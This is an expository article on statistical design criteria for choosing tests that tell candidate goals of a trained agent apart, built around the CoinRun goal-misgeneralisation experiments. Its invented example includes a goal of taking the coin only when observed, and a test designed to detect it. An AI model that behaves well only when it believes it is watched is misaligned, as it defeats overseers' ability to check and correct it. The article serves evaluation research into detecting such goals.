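# Choosing tests to tell many possible goals apart: max-min and averaged design criteria

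## Telling many possible goals apart with a limited number of tests

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to divide a limited number of observations among the available experiments. One part of it, discrimination between hypotheses, deals with cases where several models could explain the same system and the experimenter wants the observations most likely to tell them apart. Statisticians developed the main criteria for choosing these observations in the 1960s and 1970s, and chemists and drug researchers use them to choose between rival equations for a reaction rate or a dose response.

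Finding out what goal a trained artificial agent pursues is a problem of the same form. Different goals can lead to identical behaviour in familiar situations, so the observer has to place the agent in unfamiliar ones, and every trial takes time and computing. With two candidate goals, the observer looks for the situation in which they would lead to the most different behaviour. With many candidates, a situation that separates one pair often fails to separate another, so the observer must decide which pairs to use the trials on.

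### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. The agents earned reward only for reaching the coin. In all the standard training levels, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something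 other than the goal its trainers intended.

A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralisation. Trainers can reduce the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. An observer who receives a finished agent cannot change its training and can only test it.

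One test rarely identifies an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues noted that their agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, which would also explain what it did when the coin moved. So they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent drawn to the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but theirs kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a separate maze game, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line to see whether it had learned the colour or the shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Each new hypothesis about the goal required a new situation, and moving the coin would not have helped to answer the question about colour.

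How well a test separates goals also depends on what the observer records. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lay in its path. The number of coins collected was therefore weak evidence of the agent's goal. Watching the agent was more informative, since in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin sat in view behind it.

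### Goals, tests, runs and designs

A goal hypothesis is a candidate account of what an agent pursues, precise enough to predict how likely each action is in each test. A test is a situation in which the observer can place the agent and record its behaviour, and one use of a test is a run. A design specifies what share of the available runs each test gets. If a design gives test A a share of 0.25 and the observer can make 40 runs, test A gets ten. When a share does not give a whole number of runs, the observer rounds the number, as *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (Dette, Melas and Shpilev, 2012) describes. Because a design is defined by shares, the best design does not depend on how many runs are available.

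A goal hypothesis must make precise predictions. "The agent likes coins" is not yet a goal hypothesis, because it doesn't specify how often such an agent would fall into a pit on the way or pick up a coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues discuss two ways of getting from a reward to a probability of behaviour. One is to use a formula in which the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with the reward it earns. The other is to train fresh agents on that reward and count what they do, which they consider too resource-intensive in practice. No test can tell some pairs of rewards apart. For example, if one reward is double another, the same behaviour is best under both, and the two count as a single goal hypothesis.

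There is some evidence that agents' choices are regular enough for this sort of prediction. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, then offered them pairs of objects they had not met together. They gave each object one score per agent and predicted that the agent would favour the object with the higher score. These predictions matched the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs held back from the fitting. The agents were small and the mazes simple, but the agents' choices between unfamiliar pairs could easily have been erratic.

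A small invented example, loosely based on CoinRun, is enough to show how the criteria behave. An observer has four goal hypotheses about an agent:

- Goal 1 is to get the coin.
- Goal 2 is to reach the right-hand end of the level.
- Goal 3 is to get any round yellow object, of which the coin is one.
- Goal 4 is to get the coin only when someone appears to be watching. It is improbable but dangerous, since an agent that pursues it behaves well whenever it believes that a person is checking.

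The observer has three tests and in each run records only whether the agent takes the coin. Test A moves the coin away from the right-hand end and off the direct path. Test B leaves the coin in its usual place and adds a round yellow decoy. Test C also leaves the coin in its usual place, but gives the agent every sign that nobody is watching. The table gives the observer's probability for each goal before any test (the prior probability) and the chance that an agent with that goal takes the coin.

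| Goal hypothesis | Prior | Test A: coin moved | Test B: yellow decoy | Test C: apparently unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the coin | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2. Reach the right-hand end | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3. Get any round yellow object | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4. Get the coin only when observed | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The highest probability is 0.9 because even a coin-seeking agent sometimes dies before reaching the coin. The decoy has a weak effect because an agent that wants round yellow things usually still gets the coin and only occasionally takes the decoy.

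### The T-criterion for two hypotheses

The best-known score for a pair of hypotheses is the T-criterion, which Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov introduced in 1975. A simpler rule had preceded it. As Wiens recounts in *Robust Discrimination Designs*, Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965 to fit both models to the data so far and to take the next observation where the squared difference between their predictions is largest. Atkinson and Fedorov turned the squared difference into a score for a whole design. They took one model as true, with known parameters, and let the rival adjust its own parameters to imitate it:

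T(w) = min over θ of Σ w(x) · [m₁(x) − m₂(x, θ)]²

Here w(x) is the share of runs that the design gives to test x, and the sum runs over all the tests. The average result that the first hypothesis predicts in test x is m₁(x), and m₂(x, θ) is the rival's prediction when its free parameters take the value θ. A T-optimal design makes T as large as possible. The question it answers, as *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test* (2026) restates it, is whether the rival can still mimic the assumed truth on the chosen design. (The name is ambiguous: Tarek (2026), in *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design*, uses "T-optimality" for a different criterion, the trace of a model's information matrix.)

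The minimum over θ matters a great deal when the rival hypothesis is flexible. Suppose the observer wants to separate goal 2 from the hypothesis that the agent has no goal and takes the coin with some fixed but unknown chance θ in every test. Goal 2 predicts 0.1 in test A and 0.9 in test B. If every run goes to test A, the no-goal hypothesis with θ = 0.1 fits perfectly and T is zero. If the design gives a share w to test A and the rest to test B, the best-fitting θ lies between the two predictions and T is 0.64 · w · (1 − w), which reaches its maximum of 0.16 at an even split. Atkinson and Fedorov's own example, telling a quadratic curve from a constant, had the same structure. *Optimum Designs for the Equality of Parameters in Enzyme Inhibition Kinetic Models* (Atkinson and Bogacka, 2011) reports that the T-optimal design in that case divides the observations evenly between the highest and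 lowest points of the curve.

T is directly connected to the power of a statistical test, which is the chance that the test rejects a false hypothesis. The usual F test fits the rival model to the data and checks whether the misfit is larger than noise would explain. Its power increases with the noncentrality parameter, which equals N · T / σ² for N runs with noise variance σ². For linear models, the design with the largest T therefore gives the most powerful F test, as Tommasi (2024) explains in *Optimal design of experiments for model discrimination*. Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*, give a more general but weaker result for the likelihood ratio test when one model is a special case of the other and the true departure is small. They also stress that the criterion is asymmetric, since the score can change when the experimenter takes the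 other model as true.

The gain from a good design can be large. Dette and colleagues simulated the F test of a straight line against a cubic curve with 48 observations. At a moderate departure from the line, the power was 0.438 when the observations were spread evenly over four equally spaced points and 0.641 with the T-optimal design. With no departure, both designs rejected the line about 5% of the time, as they should. The gain was larger in Atkinson and Bogacka's enzyme study. Researchers in that field often run one trial at every point of a regular grid, which here had 121 points. The grid reached between 1.1% and 3.4% of the best possible T, depending on the size of the difference between the models. Since the noncentrality parameter depends on the product of N and T, an experimenter using the grid would need roughly 30 to 90 times as many observations to get the same power as the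 optimal design.

Goal hypotheses like those in the example have no free parameters. Each one predicts a fixed chance of taking the coin in each test, so there is nothing to minimise over. The pair score is therefore the average squared difference between the two goals' predicted chances, weighted by the design's shares. It is the same whichever of the two goals is true. The next table lists the squared differences for all the pairs, and its last column gives the score of a design that assigns shares a, b and c to tests A, B and C.

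| Pair of goals | Test A | Test B | Test C | Score of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.64a |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01b |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64c |
| 2 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.64a + 0.01b |
| 2 and 4 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64a + 0.64c |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.01b + 0.64c |

Goals 1 and 3 are nearly indistinguishable because their predictions differ only slightly in every available test. Goal 3 is easy to tell from the other two goals, so the difficulty is specific to this pair.

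### Kullback–Leibler divergence as evidence per run

Squared differences suit measurements whose noise is the same everywhere. They can mislead for yes-or-no outcomes, because a result with a predicted chance of 0.9 varies less from run to run than one with a chance of 0.5. The usual remedy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists "information for discrimination" among the divergence's names.

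Suppose the observer is weighing goal 1 against a rival. By Bayes' rule, each run multiplies the odds between them by a ratio: the probability of the observed outcome under goal 1, divided by its probability under the rival. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so every run adds a certain amount of evidence, positive or negative. The KL divergence is the average amount added per run when goal 1 is true. If goal 1 gives the coin a chance p and the rival gives it a chance q, then

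KL = p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln 100 = 4.605 nats of evidence. In test A, agents with goals 1 and 2 take the coin with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 1.758 nats per run, so about 3 runs are enough. Each coin taken multiplies the odds by 9 and each coin missed divides them by 9, so three coins in a row give 729 to 1. In test B, the probabilities for goals 1 and 3 are 0.9 and 0.8, and the KL divergence is only 0.0367 nats per run. A coin taken multiplies the odds by 1.125 and a coin missed halves them, so the observer needs about 126 runs on average. If the agent has goal 1, the odds have only about an even chance of having passed 100 to 1 after 126 runs, since a couple of unlucky deaths can cancel the evidence from a dozen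 successes.

The divergence is not symmetric. If goal 3 is the true one, test B yields 0.0444 nats per run in its favour, so about 104 runs are enough. The divergence also doesn't follow the squared difference exactly. Contrasts of 1.0 against 0.9, 0.9 against 0.8 and 0.6 against 0.5 all have a squared difference of 0.01, but they need about 44, 126 and 229 runs. The two scores agree for normally distributed measurements with equal noise, because the KL divergence is then the squared difference divided by 2σ². López‐Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir (2007), in *An optimal experimental design criterion for discriminating between non‐normal models*, used this to extend the T-criterion to other kinds of data by replacing the squared difference with the KL divergence and keeping the minimum over the rival's parameters.

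Figures from Armstrong and colleagues show how weak a real test can be. After they retrained an agent to go for the coin, it got the coin in 71.70% of the levels with random positions, compared with 55.50% for a policy that only moves right. If those rates are the predictions of "get the coin" and "go right", one level provides 0.0555 nats, and the observer needs about 83 levels to reach odds of 100 to 1. That makes the test closer in strength to the yellow decoy than to test A. Test A needs far fewer levels to tell the two goals apart because it places the coin where an agent heading right would seldom touch it.

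Priors change the starting odds but not the evidence from each run. The observer in the example begins at 5 to 1 for goal 1 over goal 3, which cuts the number of runs needed from 126 to about 82. The observer also begins at 50 to 1 for goal 1 over goal 4. If the agent is pursuing goal 4, the evidence has to reverse those odds and then reach 100 to 1 the other way, a factor of 5,000. Five runs of test C would do that on average, so goal 4 takes few runs to detect as long as the design includes test C.

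### Many pairs and one budget

With k goals there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four goals give 6 pairs and ten give 45. The number of comparisons doubles when the score depends on which goal in the pair is true. For this reason, Braess and Dette (2013), in *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models*, count six comparisons for only three models. They report that T-optimal designs are hard to compute with existing methods once there are more than two comparisons. Much of that difficulty comes from the rival models' free parameters. When the predictions are fixed, each pair's score is a weighted sum of the design's shares, as in the last column of the table above, and the computation is easy.

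When tests take little effort, experimenters can run all of them. Brown and Young used 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and ran each agent 100 times in mazes with each pair, for a total of 27,600 runs per agent. That many runs are seldom possible when the system is large or when the tests need a person to stage a convincing situation.

When the number of runs is limited, runs used to tell one pair of goals apart may do little for another pair. In the example, the best design for telling goal 1 from goal 2 puts every run in test A, but it scores zero for goals 1 and 3 and for goals 1 and 4. The best design for goals 1 and 3 uses only test B, and the best for goals 1 and 4 uses only test C, so no design is best for all three pairs. An equal split still separates some pairs far better than others. With 30 runs, it puts ten in each test. If goal 1 is true, the average evidence from the ten runs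 of test A would bring the odds against goal 2 to about 43 million to 1, far more than needed, while the average evidence from the ten runs of test B would bring the odds against goal 3 to only about 1.4 to 1.

If goal 1 is true and starts at even odds against each rival, raising those odds to 100 to 1 against every rival takes about 132 runs on average, and 126 of them use the yellow decoy. An observer limited to 30 runs must either leave goals 1 and 3 largely unresolved or use nearly all the runs to tell them apart and still fall well short of 100 to 1. The choice between these options depends on how the design criterion combines the six pair scores into one number, for instance by averaging them or by taking only the smallest.

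## Averaging the separation over all pairs of goals

The simplest way to combine the pair scores is to take a weighted average of them. For k competing models, Braess and Dette score a design w by

T_p(w) = Σ p_ij · T_ij(w)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different models, so it has up to k(k − 1) nonzero terms. T_ij(w) is the T-criterion with model i taken as true and model j as its rival, and the weights p_ij are nonnegative and sum to 1. Each term has its own best-fitting values for the rival's free parameters, so a model that is the rival in three comparisons has three sets of fitted parameters. Atkinson and Fedorov's extension to several models required the experimenter to pick one model in advance and test it against all the others. Braess and Dette wanted a criterion that could treat the models alike.

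The experimenter has to choose the weights. Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2018), in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*, describe p_ij as the importance of comparing model i with model j, and arrange the weights in a square "comparison table" that the experimenter fills in before any computation starts. A weight of zero drops a comparison. For example, to decide whether a curve is a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, Braess and Dette keep only two of the six comparisons, the quadratic against the line and the cubic against the quadratic, because experimenters commonly test the degree of a polynomial in those steps. An observer of an agent could also base the weights on the current probabilities of the goals, as the Box–Hill criterion does, or on how serious it would be to mistake one goal for another.

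### Checking that a design is optimal

An equivalence theorem lets the experimenter check a design without comparing it with every other design. Take a design w, and let θ*_ij be the parameters with which rival j best imitates model i under that design. Then compute, for each available test x,

ψ(x, w) = Σ p_ij · [m_i(x) − m_j(x, θ*_ij)]²

The function ψ(x, w) is the weighted squared difference in test x when the rivals keep their current parameters. The design w is optimal if and only if ψ(x, w) is no larger than T_p(w) for every available test x. For an optimal design, the two are equal in each test that receives runs. Braess and Dette assume that the predictions vary smoothly with the parameters and that each rival has a unique best fit.

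The reason is that T_p(w) is the average of ψ over the design's runs. If some test has a ψ above that average, moving a few runs to it raises the score. Now suppose that no test does, and let v be any other design. Refitting the rivals under v cannot increase their distance from the models they are fitted to, so T_p(v) is at most the average of ψ over the runs of v. That average is at most the largest ψ, which is at most T_p(w), so v scores no higher than w.

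By the same argument, a design's score is at least T_p(w) / max ψ times the best possible score. An experimenter can therefore stop the computation when this guaranteed efficiency is high enough, without knowing the optimum. Tommasi suggests stopping at 0.99.

Comparing goal 2 with the no-goal hypothesis illustrates the check. If the observer splits the runs evenly between tests A and B, the best-fitting fixed chance of taking the coin is 0.5. Goal 2 predicts 0.1 in test A and 0.9 in tests B and C, so ψ is 0.16 in all three. T is also 0.16, which proves that the even split is optimal. With three quarters of the runs in test A, the best-fitting chance is 0.3, T is 0.12, and ψ is 0.04 in test A but 0.36 in test B, so the observer should move runs to test B. The guaranteed efficiency of this second design is 0.12 / 0.36, or 33%, although its true efficiency is 75%. The guarantee can be far below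 the true efficiency when a design is some way from the best one.

### Why one test can take every run

When all the goal hypotheses predict fixed chances, as in the running example, the value of ψ in a test no longer depends on the design, and the criterion becomes

T_p(w) = Σ w(x) · S(x), where S(x) = Σ p_ij · [m_i(x) − m_j(x)]²

Each test x has a single number S(x), and the design's score is the average of these numbers, weighted by each test's share of the runs. This average cannot exceed the largest S(x), so putting every run in the test with the largest S(x) always maximizes the score, even if that test cannot separate some pairs of goals at all.

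In the running example, an observer might give each of the six pairs a weight of 1/6. Test A separates goal 2 from the three other goals, so its S is 3 × 0.64 / 6 = 0.32. Test C has the same S because it separates goal 4 from the three other goals equally well. Test B separates goal 3 from the others, but so weakly that its S is only 0.005. Any design that divides all the runs between tests A and C is therefore optimal, whatever the split. The KL divergence gives the same result, with 0.879 nats per run for tests A and C and 0.020 for test B.

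The tied designs differ a great deal in what they can detect. If every run goes to test A, the observer cannot tell goal 4, the dangerous one, from goal 1. An even split between A and C separates every pair except goals 1 and 3. Both designs score 0.32. Ties also occur with more flexible models. In *Optimal Discrimination Designs*, Dette and Titoff (2009) found a family of T-optimal designs for telling the cubic 1 + x + x³ from a straight line. They suggest choosing among such designs by optimising a second criterion. The observer could likewise choose the even split because it leaves only one pair unseparated.

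But small changes to the weights break the tie. Weights based on current probabilities favour test A, since goal 4 has a prior of only 0.01. Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the observer divides up the hypotheses. Suppose the observer replaces goal 2 with two versions, "reach the right-hand end" and "reach the wall at the right-hand end", which make the same predictions in all three tests. Test A now separates six of the ten pairs and test C only four, so their scores become 0.384 and 0.256. The only optimal design then puts every run in test A, so splitting goal 2 into versions that no test can tell apart has left the experiment unable to single out goal 4.

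Raising the weight on a neglected pair doesn't produce a compromise either. If the observer gives the pair of goals 1 and 3 a weight p and divides the remaining weight equally among the other five pairs, test B gets no runs until p reaches 38/39 (about 97.4%), and gets all of them above that value.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid algorithms for generating optimal designs for discriminating multiple nonlinear models*, warn that badly chosen weights can produce a design with low efficiency for some pairs. For goals with fixed predictions, choosing the weights more carefully does not solve the problem, because under any weights a mixture of tests can at best tie with the best single test.

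### How free parameters spread the runs

For a fixed value of the rival's parameters, the misfit is linear in the shares. T_ij is the smallest of these misfits over all parameter values, and the minimum of a set of linear functions is concave. A mixture of two designs therefore scores at least the average of their scores, and may score more than either. For goal 2 against the no-goal hypothesis, tests A and B each score zero alone, but the even split scores 0.16.

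In *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets*, Harman and Müller (2020) give a small example of the change from one test to several. They compare a straight line through the origin with an exponential curve, using six observations between x = 1 and x = 2 and a criterion closely related to T. When the parameters are almost fixed, the best design puts all six observations at x = 2, where the two curves are furthest apart. As the parameters are allowed to vary more widely, the best design uses two points and eventually three.

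Concavity allows the best design to spread runs across tests but does not guarantee that it will. Suppose the average has only two terms, with weight p on goal 2 against the no-goal hypothesis and weight 1 − p on goal 1 against goal 2. If a share w of the runs goes to test A and the rest to test B, the score is 0.64 · (w − p · w²). The best design uses test B only if p is greater than one half. When p is three quarters, for example, it puts two thirds of the runs in test A and one third in test B.

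### Averaging efficiencies

Test B's disadvantage is partly due to scale. No design can score more than 0.01 for goals 1 and 3, while the best possible score for every other pair is 0.64. Tommasi (2007) proposed a criterion for several models that averages efficiencies rather than scores. A design's efficiency for a pair is its score divided by the best score possible for that pair, so it lies between 0 and 1. As Braess and Dette point out, this is equivalent to the original average with different weights, since dividing a pair's score by a constant has the same effect as dividing its weight by that constant.

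With equal weights on the six efficiencies, tests A and C each score 0.5 in the running example, and test B scores 0.17. The ratio of the higher score to the lower falls from 64 to about 3, but the criterion is still linear, so test B still gets no runs. All the runs switch to test B when the weight on the pair of goals 1 and 3 reaches about 37%, down from 97.4%.

An example in Tommasi's 2024 lecture shows that maximizing an average of efficiencies can put every observation at one point, even when the models have free parameters. Tommasi considers three models of how the chance of success depends on a quantity x between 0 and 1, and compares each with a larger model that contains all three. Two of the models have no constant term, so at x = 0 they predict a chance of one half whatever their parameters. The larger model, taken as true, predicts about 0.73 there. When the average includes only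 those two models, the best design puts every observation at x = 0 for any choice of weights. That design cannot distinguish the larger model from the third model, whose free constant term lets it match 0.73 exactly.

### Multiplying the pair scores

Another option is to multiply the pair scores, raising each to the power of its weight. The product is zero if any pair with a positive weight has a score of zero, so an optimal design separates every such pair that some test can separate. Pukelsheim and Rosenberger's *Experimental Designs for Model Discrimination* uses geometric mixtures of this kind in designs for choosing between second- and third-degree polynomials. May and Tommasi's *Model selection and parameter estimation in non-linear nested models* (2011) multiplies the KL efficiencies for several pairs of models by factors that measure how precisely the experiment estimates each model's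 parameters.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of ln T_ij. This sum is concave, and May and Tommasi prove an equivalence theorem for their version of it. In the plain average, an extra run adds the same amount to a pair's score whether that score is high or close to zero, but the product depends on the proportional increase, so an extra run helps most for the pairs with the lowest scores. It makes no difference whether the observer multiplies scores or efficiencies, because the best possible scores are constants and only add a fixed amount to the logarithm.

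The effect is easiest to see if the observer gives weight only to the three pairs that include goal 1. Their scores are 0.64a, 0.01b and 0.64c, where a, b and c are the shares of tests A, B and C. The weighted product of these scores is largest when the shares equal the weights, so a pair with a weight of 0.01 gets 1% of the runs. The constants 0.64 and 0.01 drop out, so how hard a pair is to separate does not affect how many runs it gets.

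With equal weights on all six pairs, the best shares are about 42% for test A, 17% for test B and 42% for test C. Tests A and C each separate three pairs well, but test B matters for only one pair, which no other test can separate. The table compares this design with two that are optimal for the plain average.

| Efficiency for each pair | All runs in test A | Even split between A and C | Best design for the product |
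|---|---|---|---|
| Goals 1 and 2 | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Goals 1 and 3 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Goals 1 and 4 | 0% | 50% | 42% |
| Goals 2 and 3 | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Goals 2 and 4 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Goals 3 and 4 | 0% | 50% | 42% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 44% |

Using the product thus lowers average efficiency by six percentage points and leaves no pair at zero. But a positive score may be too small to be useful. Out of 30 runs, the design assigns about five to test B. If goal 1 is true, their average evidence moves even odds between goals 1 and 3 to only about 1.2 to 1. Odds of 100 to 1 require 126 runs of test B on average, which under this design means about 750 runs in total. With a small budget, the observer uses a sixth of the runs on test B but learns almost nothing about that pair.

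### Computing the best design

For goals with fixed predictions, the observer finds the best design for the average by looking for the largest S(x), and the product requires only the maximisation of a smooth function of a few shares. With free parameters, every evaluation of T_p means refitting all the rivals. The standard method is an exchange algorithm that Atkinson and Fedorov proposed in 1975. It uses the equivalence theorem to decide where to add runs:

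1. Choose a starting design and find the best-fitting parameters of every rival.
2. Compute ψ for every test and find the test where it is largest.
3. Multiply all the current shares by 1 − α and add α to the share of that test.
4. Refit the rivals and repeat with a smaller α.

The values of α must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. If the sum were finite, the design might stop moving before it reached the optimum. The usual conditions also require the squares of the values to have a finite sum. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... meets all three conditions.

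Suppose the observer applies the algorithm to goal 2 and the no-goal hypothesis, using only tests A and B and starting with 75% of the runs in test A. The first step moves half of test A's runs to test B, reducing test A's share to 37.5%. The next two steps take it to 58.3% and then 43.8%. Each step overshoots the optimum of 50%, but by less each time.

Braess and Dette observed similar oscillations in an example with two polynomial comparisons. The guaranteed efficiency reached 92% after eight steps, fell to 58% after ten and returned to 92% after twelve. The designs were better than these guarantees, scoring 0.124, 0.119 and 0.124 at those steps against an optimum of 0.125. But an experimenter who didn't know the optimum would have had only the guarantee to judge them by. The algorithm also spread the observations over six points, while the optimal design needs only three.

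The difficulties grow with the number of comparisons. Braess and Dette took four models of how a patient's response depends on the dose of a drug, for doses from 0 to 500. They gave equal weights to six comparisons, with 15 free parameters in total. With the exchange algorithm, they could not find a design with a guaranteed efficiency of even 80%. Dette, Melas and Guchenko later wrote that the algorithm fails with more than five comparisons. It converges in theory, but in practice it can need several hundred steps, refitting every rival at each one, and it keeps adding points to the design.

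Braess and Dette's own method searches for the rivals' parameters that make the largest weighted misfit in any test as small as possible. They prove that this minimum equals the highest possible T_p. Only the tests where the misfit then reaches its maximum can belong to an optimal design, and the algorithm computes the shares of those tests together. In the dose-response problem, it reached a guaranteed efficiency of 99.9% in nine steps. The resulting design gives 25.5% of the observations to dose 0, 21.2% to dose 78, 35.8% to dose 245 and 17.5% to dose 500.

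In their paper on Bayesian designs, Dette and colleagues returned to adding tests where ψ is large, but changed how the algorithm sets the shares. In each round, the algorithm adds every test at which ψ has a local peak, optimises all the shares at once, and then drops the tests whose share is practically zero. This method needed four rounds for the same dose-response problem.

Dette and colleagues developed their method for experimenters who are unsure of a model's parameters and want to treat each of many possible settings as a separate hypothesis. They listed 81 settings for one of the four dose-response models. Comparing each setting with the three other models gives 243 comparisons, and comparing those three models with each other brings the total to 246. Braess and Dette's method failed on this problem, while the new one solved it in at most 7.8 seconds on an ordinary computer. The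 best design used four doses when the settings were close together and six when they were far apart. An observer who doesn't know how often a coin-seeking agent dies on the way could list several possible death rates in the same way.

Dette, Guchenko and Melas (2015), in *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs*, adapt the method to the KL divergence. A package for the statistical language R implements both versions, but according to R-universe's *Optimal Discriminating Designs*, its KL routine covers only measurements with lognormal errors, so it does not apply to a record of whether an agent took the coin. Chen and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, a more general search that keeps a population of candidate designs and repeatedly moves each one towards the best design it has reached and the best that any of them has reached. They report that the search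 is generally faster than existing algorithms, though it may take a few runs and may find only a near-optimal design.

Some experimenters compare one pair at a time instead of combining all the pairs. In *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control*, Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues (2026) chose between models of the electric current that light produces in cells with light-sensitive proteins. They had only a few candidates and little time during the experiment, so they used a knockout tournament. In each round, they fitted two models to the data, computed the light signal for which the two predictions differed most, applied it to the cell and eventually kept the model that predicted the response better. They expect comparing all the models at once to be more efficient when there are many candidates.

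A tournament between k candidates needs only k − 1 rounds and no weights, but it does not avoid comparing nearly indistinguishable goals. If the agent in the running example pursues goal 1, goal 3 will usually beat goals 2 and 4 because it predicts the agent's behaviour better. Goal 3 will therefore usually end up facing goal 1, and that round alone takes about 126 runs.

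## The Box–Hill criterion when there are many hypotheses

An averaged criterion needs a weight for each pair of hypotheses, and the Box–Hill criterion computes these weights from the hypotheses' current probabilities. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, designed it for scientists who want to find which of several candidate mechanisms explains a phenomenon. The experimenter recalculates the criterion after every experiment and uses it to choose the conditions of the next.

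### From entropy to a sum over pairs

The derivation starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain the observer is about which hypothesis is true. If hypothesis i has probability P_i, the entropy is

H = −Σ P_i · ln P_i

The entropy is zero when one hypothesis has probability 1, and has a maximum of ln m when all m hypotheses are equally probable. For the four goals in the running example, the prior entropy is 0.990 nats, and the maximum is ln 4 = 1.386 nats.

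The observer wants the test whose outcome will reduce the entropy most on average. Let f_i(y) be the probability that hypothesis i gives to outcome y in some test, and let f(y) = Σ P_j · f_j(y) be the overall probability of that outcome. Bayes' rule changes P_i to P_i · f_i(y) / f(y). Putting these new probabilities into the entropy and averaging over the outcomes gives the expected fall:

R = Σ_i P_i Σ_y f_i(y) · ln [f_i(y) / f(y)]

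Another name for R is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the outcome. It is easy to compute for a yes-or-no outcome. For continuous measurements, the sum over y becomes an integral with a mixture of distributions inside the logarithm, which usually has no exact formula. Box and Hill therefore replaced R with an upper bound. The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

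ln f(y) ≥ Σ_j P_j · ln f_j(y)

Replacing ln f(y) with the right-hand side can only increase R. This gives

R ≤ D = Σ_{i<j} P_i · P_j · [KL(i, j) + KL(j, i)]

Here KL(i, j) is the average evidence per run for hypothesis i over hypothesis j when i is true. The sum in brackets is the symmetric KL divergence. The Box–Hill criterion selects the test with the largest D.

Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, derive the same formula more intuitively. An observer who knew that hypothesis i was true would want evidence against its rivals, and could weight the evidence against each rival by that rival's probability. Since hypothesis i is true only with probability P_i, the observer multiplies the result by P_i and sums over all the hypotheses.

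### The formula for normally distributed measurements

Suppose hypothesis i predicts a normally distributed measurement with mean m_i and variance v_i. The variance includes the measurement noise and any uncertainty about the hypothesis's own parameters. The criterion then becomes

D = ½ Σ_{i<j} P_i · P_j · [(m_i − m_j)² · (1/v_i + 1/v_j) + (v_i − v_j)² / (v_i · v_j)]

The first term in the brackets is the squared difference between the predictions, relative to their uncertainty. Hunter and Reiner's older rule did not account for this uncertainty. Schwaab and colleagues (2006) explain that its extension to many models adds up the squared differences over all pairs, even though the predictions may be much less reliable under some experimental conditions than others.

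The second term is zero when two hypotheses predict the same variance and grows as their variances move apart, so it favours tests for which the hypotheses predict different amounts of scatter. Sidik (1972), in *Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments*, mistook the term's minimum, where the variances are equal, for its maximum, and so concluded that the criterion favours experiments with equal variances.

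The product P_i · P_j gives a pair little weight if either hypothesis is improbable. Sidik saw this as an advantage because it directs the experiments towards hypotheses "still in serious contention".

If all the variances equal σ², the second term disappears and D is the weighted sum of squared differences divided by σ². *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026), which uses Box–Hill as a baseline for choosing experiments automatically, notes that the criterion then reduces to finding the largest disagreement between predictions.

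### Two hypotheses and many

With two hypotheses, the sum has only one term, and its weight P_1 · P_2 is the same for every test. As Meeter and colleagues point out, the probabilities then do not affect the choice of test, but they do affect the exact information R. Suppose goals 1 and 2 predict chances of 0.5 and 0.01 in one test, and 0.01 and 0.5 in another. Box–Hill scores the two tests equally, but if goal 1 is almost certain, the second test provides about 2.5 times as much information as the first.

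With three or more hypotheses, the probabilities affect the choice of test, because the weights differ from pair to pair and each test separates different pairs. Meeter and colleagues give the example of a set of coins, one of which has a different chance of landing heads from the rest. Tossing coin i separates the hypothesis "coin i is the odd one" from all the others. The toss's score is P_i · (1 − P_i) times a constant, which is largest when P_i is closest to one half. With more than two coins, this is always the coin currently most likely to be the odd one, so the criterion tosses that coin.

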